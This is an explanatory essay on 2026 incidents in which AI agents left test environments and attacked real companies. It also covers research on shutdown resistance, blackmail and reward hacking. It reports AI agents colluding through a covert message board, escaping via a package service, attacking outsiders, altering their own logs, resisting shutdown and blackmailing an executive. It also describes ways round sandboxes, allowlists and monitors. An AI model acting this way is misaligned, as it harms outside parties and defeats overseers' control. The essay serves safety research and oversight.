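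The September replays also showed that no single explanation fits every model. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. This is the behaviour to expect from a model that has misunderstood a limit, so clearer instructions might have prevented most of the trouble.

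Mythos 5 was much less responsive. Clearer evidence that the internet was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but didn't change its actions much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of the evidence to copies of Mythos 5 that had no history with the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. Since they had the same weights, something about being in the middle of the task must have affected how the model interpreted the evidence.

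An internal research model is harder to classify. It wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet, attacked, and stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. Stopping is consistent with an honest error, but it may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record.

Anthropic had seen similar behavior before these incidents came to light. In an April 2026 risk assessment, it reported "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks", but rated the overall risk as very low.

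### Newer models and the suspicion of being tested

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were. They counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and examined the reasoning of the models that stopped before trying this.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
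|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
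| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 were both zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found the attack impractical, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have continued. Opus 5.5 mostly cited permission and harm. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because about three-quarters of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for its reasoning.

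Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI had tested Astra before its public release, and the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that OpenAI's models were getting worse. In Anthropic's replays of the July incident, newer models including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time.

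Both trends are uncertain because models often suspect that their targets are simulated, which gives them less reason to hold back. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. They were, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people, although the attacks broke its instructions either way.

A model that thinks researchers are testing its alignment has more reason to behave well. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models did so far more often, so their low attack rates may reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both. XenoSpectrum describes this as the main disagreement between the two investigations, with Anthropic suggesting that improved alignment training may have contributed and AISI unable to rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized the test.

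A model's conduct can be harmful even when the model remarks that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 made such a remark about a living person. OpenAI found such remarks in 0.76% of its internal working traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that nothing around it is real. The false belief can also mislead the overseer. When Anthropic tested monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after the event, the software missed one Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

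### Threats of shutdown and replacement

None of the 2026 exercises threatened the model itself, so they were a weak test of whether models value their own survival. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had tested this more directly in 2025. It gave models a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer they could control. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. Palisade instructed them to allow the shutdown.

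Palisade announced its first results in May 2025. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one, while models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time. When Palisade left out the instruction to allow shutdown, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered in nine of 100 runs and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) extended the work to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Under certain wordings, some models interfered in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to.

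Shutdown prevented the models from finishing their problems, so the resistance in these figures may have come from trying to complete the task rather than to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tested this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* by telling the model plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over completing the task. The resistance disappeared, though the clarification should have made no difference to a model protecting its own existence. Palisade's larger study also found that the clarity of the instruction mattered a great deal, but models resisted more when told that they would never run again. The math problems were the same in that version, so the task explanation does not account for the increase by itself.

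Anthropic put models under more pressure in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which made each of 16 models the email agent of a fictional company. The agent read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

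The design combined two motives, since a replacement with different goals would both end the agent's existence and abandon its work. The researchers therefore tested each motive separately. Some models still resorted to blackmail when the company planned to replace the agent but shared its goals, and some did so when the company's goals conflicted with the agent's but no replacement was planned. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had found that the model tried blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described its successor as more capable and sharing its values. This result is the clearest support in these experiments for a survival motive, because the work would have continued without the model.

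Critics objected that the scenario nearly determined the outcome. The emails contained a threat, a secret and little else of interest, and a model trained on human writing may continue such a story as a thriller would. Lynch and colleagues conceded that they had left few alternatives to blackmail and had placed the important facts unusually close together. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025), most of them at AISI, compared this kind of research with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The ape researchers had relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few controls and read human traits into their subjects.

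Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it said that it was being tested. This weakens the objection that the model was merely playing along with an obvious fiction, because one would then expect more blackmail when it said that the scenario was a test. However, the comparison relies on what the model wrote, and the researchers did not assign the belief at random.

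Anthropic reported much lower rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025. That model also remarked more often that it seemed to be in a test, which raised the same doubt as the institute's results did a year later. A real incident then made the scenario look less far-fetched. After a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him, although only its work was at stake and not its survival. Anthropic described the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision, and in the summer of 2026 it ran new simulations on models from six developers.

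### Whether learned cheating spreads

Models may learn to disregard limits during training. Developers often train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, as measured by a program. A model can sometimes get the reward by cheating, for instance by making a test report a pass when the code does not work. This cheating, called *reward hacking*, is common. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* records that in July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Reward hacking is mainly a nuisance if it stays within the kind of task where the model learned it, but if it spreads, training for success at ordinary work could produce a model that disregards limits generally.

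An early experiment found that training a model to game its tasks rarely led it to tamper with its own reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, beginning with flattery. They then gave it the chance to alter the program that calculated its reward, which it had never done in training. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while models without the earlier training never did.

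In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model written material about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training that were open to such cheating. Misbehaviour rose on every measure at about the time the model learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they simply asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses, though nobody had trained it to deceive.

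When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The researchers proposed that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be a system that breaks rules, while one with permission learns only a way of doing the task. This complicates the distinction between crossing limits to complete a task and crossing them to escape. A model may at first cross limits only to succeed at its work, but if training rewards this, it may come to cross them even when doing so doesn't help the work.

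After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled that training but remained misaligned on many agentic tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected a similar gap in Mythos 5, which gave sensible answers to direct questions and then acted against them during a long, difficult job. They suggested that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion helps to complete the task, but they did not have access to the training data.

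Anthropic did have access, and its findings only partly support that idea. It found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, so the training tasks did not appear to reward such reasoning directly. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced the bias. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Its pre-release tests had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly, partly because none had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

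## Cases in which AI agents left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do either. The case is unusually well documented, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators each published an account. It also closely resembles the thought experiment, since the agents got out by using something OpenAI had given them for their work.

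### What OpenAI's enclosure was for

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure their full ability, and it relied on the environment for safety. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, which was supposed to be cut off from the internet, OpenAI's other systems and the other agents.

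Programming usually involves installing ready-made pieces of software, called packages, so complete isolation would have hindered the agents' work. OpenAI therefore let them use an internal service that fetched packages from the internet for them. OpenAI's technical report explains that this was partly a safety measure, since the agents would not have to contact public websites themselves. The agents used the service to leave messages for one another. They also got out of their test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the service, which let them use its internet connection as their own.

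In Lampson's terms, the service gave the agents a storage channel. OpenAI had also given the service the internet access that the agents lacked, so they only needed to gain control over what the service did to get online. The test environment also did not meet Babcock and colleagues' requirement to keep simultaneous tests apart.

### Two months of warning signs

The trouble began on 8 May, during training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some were getting online using what they had read.

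People at OpenAI noticed parts of this several times, as the technical report records:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent doing both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the run need not stop |
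| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Staff found that someone had taken administrator control, and took the service offline |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation |

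Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the two cases on 20 July and disclosed its part on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the same day that a combination of models had driven the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

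The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, because the staff who investigated it already knew about the message board and knew that agents were using the package service to reach further into the network. But when the service failed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as missing several warnings and failing to act on them, and OpenAI agreed that some early signs should have led to a faster response.

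The July repair did not last either. Staff closed the weaknesses they had found, restricted what agents could ask of the service and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had made a new message board by a different method and found another way onto the internet. The argument that people can learn from containment failures depends on each repair making the next failure less likely. Here the engineers fixed particular faults but kept a service that connected the agents to one another and to the outside world.

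### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed that only one or two agents were involved.

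About 95% of the agents were copies of the unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

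The agents soon organised themselves. The agent that had started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more time left, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others. The agents agreed on ways to reserve shared files, pause one another's work and veto proposals. Some began signing their messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it worked.

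METR also noticed that agents understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without context, perhaps because the readers were copies of the same or a similar model doing similar work. Schroeder de Witt warned about this kind of shared code. OpenAI had designed the sandboxes as if each agent were alone, but each could potentially have colluded with thousands of others.

The agents made confident predictions that turned out false, overwrote one another's work and disabled their own machines in failed experiments. Their advantages over the people supervising them were speed, numbers and skill at finding flaws in software. Alexander's captives have a similar advantage over the demons.

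### What the agents were after

METR found that most of the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that would score their work. In an early report at the end of July, Fortune (2026) had written instead that they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. An agent with an impossible task could never pass such a check honestly, so the agents looked for a way to fool the scorer. They hoped to learn how it worked from records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face.

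OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so any of these agents could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had. Hundreds of them attacked another company to get around this nonexistent check.

METR's evidence on motives comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. About 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or the records of other agents' runs. These motives overlapped heavily, with 97 of the agents showing some interest in the scorer and 89 showing some interest in solutions or records. An AI model sorted the agents by motive, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR's account fits this attack better, because many of the agents were already convinced that their tasks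 had no solution.

On either account, the agents aimed to pass their test, which supports the task explanation over the escape explanation. But the task does not explain everything they did. In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in getting shared equipment or login credentials, and 21 aimed to help their peers or strengthen the group. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped considering their own tasks and were collecting access that might be useful to the group later. Barrat predicted that a machine with almost any goal would seek resources in this way, and these agents began doing so within a few days of starting an ordinary assignment.

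The belief that the attack was a legitimate part of the exercise explains little of the agents' behaviour in this case. METR looked for signs of this belief in between 10 and 30 transcripts and found none. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to harm a real company's systems until a fellow agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation.

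A small minority of agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. No agent told a human, and METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents also altered the records of their own actions, although METR found only small-scale tests of this.

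This case is the clearest example so far of AI systems cooperating with one another and leaving people out, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to. It is less clear whether different models would do the same, because nearly all these agents were copies of a single model whose training had rewarded teamwork.

### What held at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had not built its systems to contain AI agents, but several of its defences worked. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring connected scattered warning signs and revealed the intrusion. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the models, datasets or applications it offers to the public, and verified that its published software was clean. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), which draws on a later timeline from the company, records that Hugging Face's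 credential store refused 84 operations. OpenAI reports that the agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code that never became part of a product.

The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its network and copied four private collections of code. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) counts about 17,600 recorded actions and says the agents reached five customer datasets. He points out that the agents may have been able to make an unauthorised software release, even though they did not make one.

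The absence of other damage is also weak evidence that the barriers worked. The agents were looking for information about a scorer and had little reason to damage anything. One could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but did not, because it judged the ethical risk too great. The 84 refusals are better evidence of a barrier's strength, because in those cases the agents tried and failed.

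### How long it takes to read 70,000 messages

The agents produced the 70,000 messages and files in about five days. An overseer who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 583 hours to read them all, or more than 14 working weeks of 40 hours. Keeping up would have required five people reading around the clock, or a staff of about 15 on eight-hour shifts.

A large company could pay people to read the messages, but they would first have to know that the message board existed. Even 30 seconds per message is an optimistic estimate, because the messages were mostly dense strings of abbreviations and many of the files were compressed. METR also had a larger set of records, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, which often ran to many millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. If each transcript had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words,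 a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

METR's three investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. It made mistakes that went undetected for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When one AI reviewer re-examined a malicious change that an agent had proposed at Hugging Face, it suggested that the act might be less worrying because the other agents on the board had approved it.

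Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and did in hours what it said would usually take days.

OpenAI already had software that automatically checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The version available at the time would probably have done worse, because OpenAI improved the software after the incident specifically to detect this kind of behaviour.

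### Models that were online by mistake

Anthropic had reported a smaller breach in April 2026, when its model Claude Mythos Preview contacted a researcher from a test environment that was supposed to be closed. The model had been told to try to get out and send a message, so the episode mainly showed that it was able to do so. In its September assessment, however, Anthropic said the model had acted recklessly in other tests, for example by searching for users' credentials.

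In Anthropic's four later incidents, the models did not have to break out of their test environments, because they already had a way out. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its hacking evaluations for cases in which a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six runs. In each, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the exercises, had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed.

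The incident that Anthropic then considered most serious involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the same real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers around the world use. The library's security systems removed the software after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems, and the model used what it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped.

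The first search had missed a batch of transcripts. When Anthropic went through them in August, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. The failed attempt to abort matters for the design of test environments, because an agent that cannot report a broken task can only keep running, and under pressure to produce a result it may look for one outside the environment. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe.

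The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic began its search only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and without that search these cases might never have been discovered.

TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, but that the public learned of it only in September, from *The Wall Street Journal*. Irregular also ran that evaluation. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the failure to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. CNN had reported in August that a Meta model also hacked another company during testing.

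Because of the link to one contractor, Anthropic's four incidents and Google's one may share a cause, so they are not five independent signs that test environments leak. They are stronger evidence about the models, because two developers trained them separately, and models from both attacked real companies once a connection was available.

### The September pause

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and that its largest planned runs were still on hold. In late September, OpenAI again paused training, including that of its latest models. According to Condon (2026), OpenAI announced this pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions.

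Those incidents were comparatively mild. Agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Others found keys to a Department of Education data service but collected only public information. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into one of the department's websites. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

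TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to an escape on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and a kill switch failed. This seems to have been the immediate reason for the pause. Less than four weeks before the escape, OpenAI had described the stronger isolation and monitoring it was introducing after the Hugging Face case.

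Barnett and colleagues expect developers to observe such failures and correct them, and OpenAI did stop, investigate and announce further safeguards each time. No one has reported a lasting catastrophe from any of these cases. But developers can correct such failures only if they can stop a model that has left its test environment. A failed kill switch is therefore more worrying than another gap in containment, even if the model does little harm on that occasion.

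### Faulty engineering or bad conduct

Developers have explained these cases in two ways. One is that people built and monitored the test environments poorly, so models doing hacking exercises hacked the wrong targets. The other is that the models behaved badly, because they had enough information to know they should stop and continued anyway.

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). It reasoned that the models had been told they were offline and had believed it. By September it had changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It described the models' reasoning as biased and their conduct as reckless, but still thought that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been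 offline as intended.

Containment and a model's own behaviour can each prevent harm, so comparisons in which only one of them changes are more informative. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The environment was the same, so the difference lay in the models, although the newer ones took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The UK AI Security Institute's test also suggests that the model matters, because most of the models did not interfere with outsiders even though all had the same internet access.

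Changing the instructions and software that a model runs with also makes a large difference. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it during ExploitGym. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. The people containing a model control these as well as the barriers around it, but OpenAI had left them out.

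The faults in OpenAI's enclosure may have produced some of the bad conduct, because a model that finds leaks during training can learn to look for more. The model that led the attack had been in training while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet through the package service. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the system became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced such probing.

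The engineering explanation is the more hopeful one for the argument about the captive, because more careful containment could work better. Anthropic and Irregular had not checked whether their exercises were offline. OpenAI left its monitors off and let a run continue after an alert. None of these cases therefore tests containment that was both well built and closely watched. But OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the package service had known about. More care would have caught the agents sooner, but it could not have guaranteed that the service was free of unknown flaws.

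### How far the cases apply to other work

Most of these agents were taking hacking tests with their usual safeguards switched off. A model told to break into a computer has been asked to do something that would be alarming elsewhere, and it has to judge only which computer to attack. Anthropic considers the conduct in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything, and believes the safeguards on its released models would provide further protection.

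Agents have also gone beyond their limits or instructions while doing work that an office might assign, not just during hacking tasks. OpenAI's first warnings came from agents that needed files for a spreadsheet and a protein problem, and the incidents on government websites began with requests to gather information. These agents did far less damage than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

These reports also do not include enough information to calculate how often agents leave their test environments. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but that total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did. The rate among runs that did reach the internet must be higher, but nobody has published that rate. OpenAI disclosed only that it had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the message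 board were at most 6% of them. METR selected its transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so they provide little information about the agents that worked on their tasks and never found it.

Developers also decide much of what outsiders can learn. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first message board in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. METR took no payment and stood by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its judgements in drafting and editing.

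## How AI systems at work are enclosed today

Most AI agents in ordinary use have far more contact with the outside world than OpenAI meant to give the agents it was testing in July 2026. Users want their agents to read email, change files and run programs, and developers have widened the agents' access as the agents have improved at this work.

### What agents may now reach

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, reports that Claude routinely has enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that its developers get more done as a result. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused outright to give Claude that much access.

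Anthropic divided the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which it called the *blast radius*. Better training and safeguards had lowered the chance, while wider access had increased the possible damage. If failures become ten times rarer but each does a hundred times as much harm, the expected harm rises tenfold. Anthropic accepted the wider access because agents could now do work that used to take a person or a whole team, so restricting them meant giving up more useful work. It made an exception in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, whose blast radius it considered too large for a general release. It still expected models with similar abilities to be released more widely once defenders had strengthened critical systems.

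Consumers now give similar access to personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts their users connect. The owner usually oversees the agent, but has no security team and connected the accounts to avoid doing the chores.

Anthropic encloses its products differently depending on who uses them. On its chat website, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and cannot access the user's files. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, works on the user's computer. It can change files in the project folder, but its sandbox blocks network connections unless the user allows them. Claude Cowork, for office workers, runs code in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer inside the real one. That code can access only the folder the user has chosen, and passwords are kept outside the virtual machine.

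These enclosures contain the model's actions, while the model itself runs outside them on Anthropic's servers. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the same arrangement for evaluations. When a model calls a tool, the software carries out that action inside the sandbox.

Anthropic has also loosened Cowork's enclosure since the first version, which kept the agent's control software inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the control software out, judging that this reduced security only slightly, and kept only the code that Claude runs in the virtual machine. It also moved out the programs that connect Claude to other software on the computer, partly because some of them had to work with databases and other programs there. Anthropic made both changes because the tighter enclosure got in the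 way of the work, and the captive's jailers face the same conflict between security and usefulness.

### Four degrees of enclosure

| Enclosure | Work that remains possible | What still passes in and out | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Analysis, writing and programming with a model and materials already inside | Files and updates that people carry in, and results that they read or carry out | None of the 2026 incidents described above began behind one |
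| Sandbox without network | Running code and editing files in a chosen folder | The contents of shared folders, the agent's instructions and its results | One agent repeatedly escaped an ordinary virtual machine but not a minimal one |
| Sandbox with a short list of permitted sites or services | Installing packages, looking things up in approved sources, using a company's own services | Anything that the permitted services can carry | Agents got online through OpenAI's package service, and a Cowork flaw let files leave through an approved site |
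| Open internet with monitoring | Most work a person can do at a computer, including email and purchases | Almost anything, unless a monitor or a person stops it | Two of seven models acted against outsiders in the UK institute's July test |

A product can move between these rows during use. Claude Code starts in the second row and moves to the third or fourth when a user approves a network connection.

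Interest in air gaps grew after the attack on Hugging Face. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reported that security experts thought ordinary network restrictions might no longer contain the models best at hacking. They said developers might have to test such models in a completely cordoned-off environment.

In October, OpenAI partly enclosed its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluating them. The models now use a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet (Kitson, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, 2026). According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

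An offline environment is not necessarily an air gap. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, and it reports that they found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. A path to the internet requires some connection, so at least some of the machines the models attacked were not air-gapped. It is much better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses through its own tests than to learn of them from another company's security team.

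The stored web also shows the drawbacks of isolation. A model can practise reading a shop's pages in a stored copy, but it can't place an order and handle the shop's response. The copy also goes out of date, so somebody has to keep checking new material and bringing it in. These drawbacks may be tolerable for an evaluation that only has to produce a score, but an air-gapped email assistant couldn't send or receive email.

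A true air gap also requires the model to be inside it. Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so a customer who wanted an air-gapped assistant would need a model that runs entirely on their own computers, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face. The best such models are some months behind the leading ones. An air gap also does not remove Alice, who reads the results and carries out the instructions.

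How well a sandbox without a network connection holds depends a great deal on how it is built. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who had GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in hacking, try to break out of a virtual machine. The model succeeded so often that the tester concluded that no off-the-shelf virtual machine is enough to contain an agent with such skills. Every extra feature, even a display, gives the agent more software to attack. A reader of Schneier's blog quoted another part of the same account, in which the agent faced Firecracker, a virtual machine designed with few features. The agent froze the computer but did not escape, although the tester thought it might have with more time.

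Information can also leak into a sandbox. In April 2026 UK AISI reported running the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent named the institute, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Chalmers expected this kind of leak even in a simulated world. Such leaks matter for testing because a model that can identify its evaluators has a good clue that it is being evaluated.

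Short lists of permitted sites can fail in a different way, because an attacker can use a permitted site to receive stolen data. Cowork has to allow traffic to Anthropic's own servers, and an outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude send other files from that folder to an attacker's account at Anthropic. The filter didn't block this because it checked only where the traffic was going. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". It changed the filter to accept only requests from the user's own session, and concluded that approving a site means allowing everything anyone can do through it.

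### How the controls work and where they are weak

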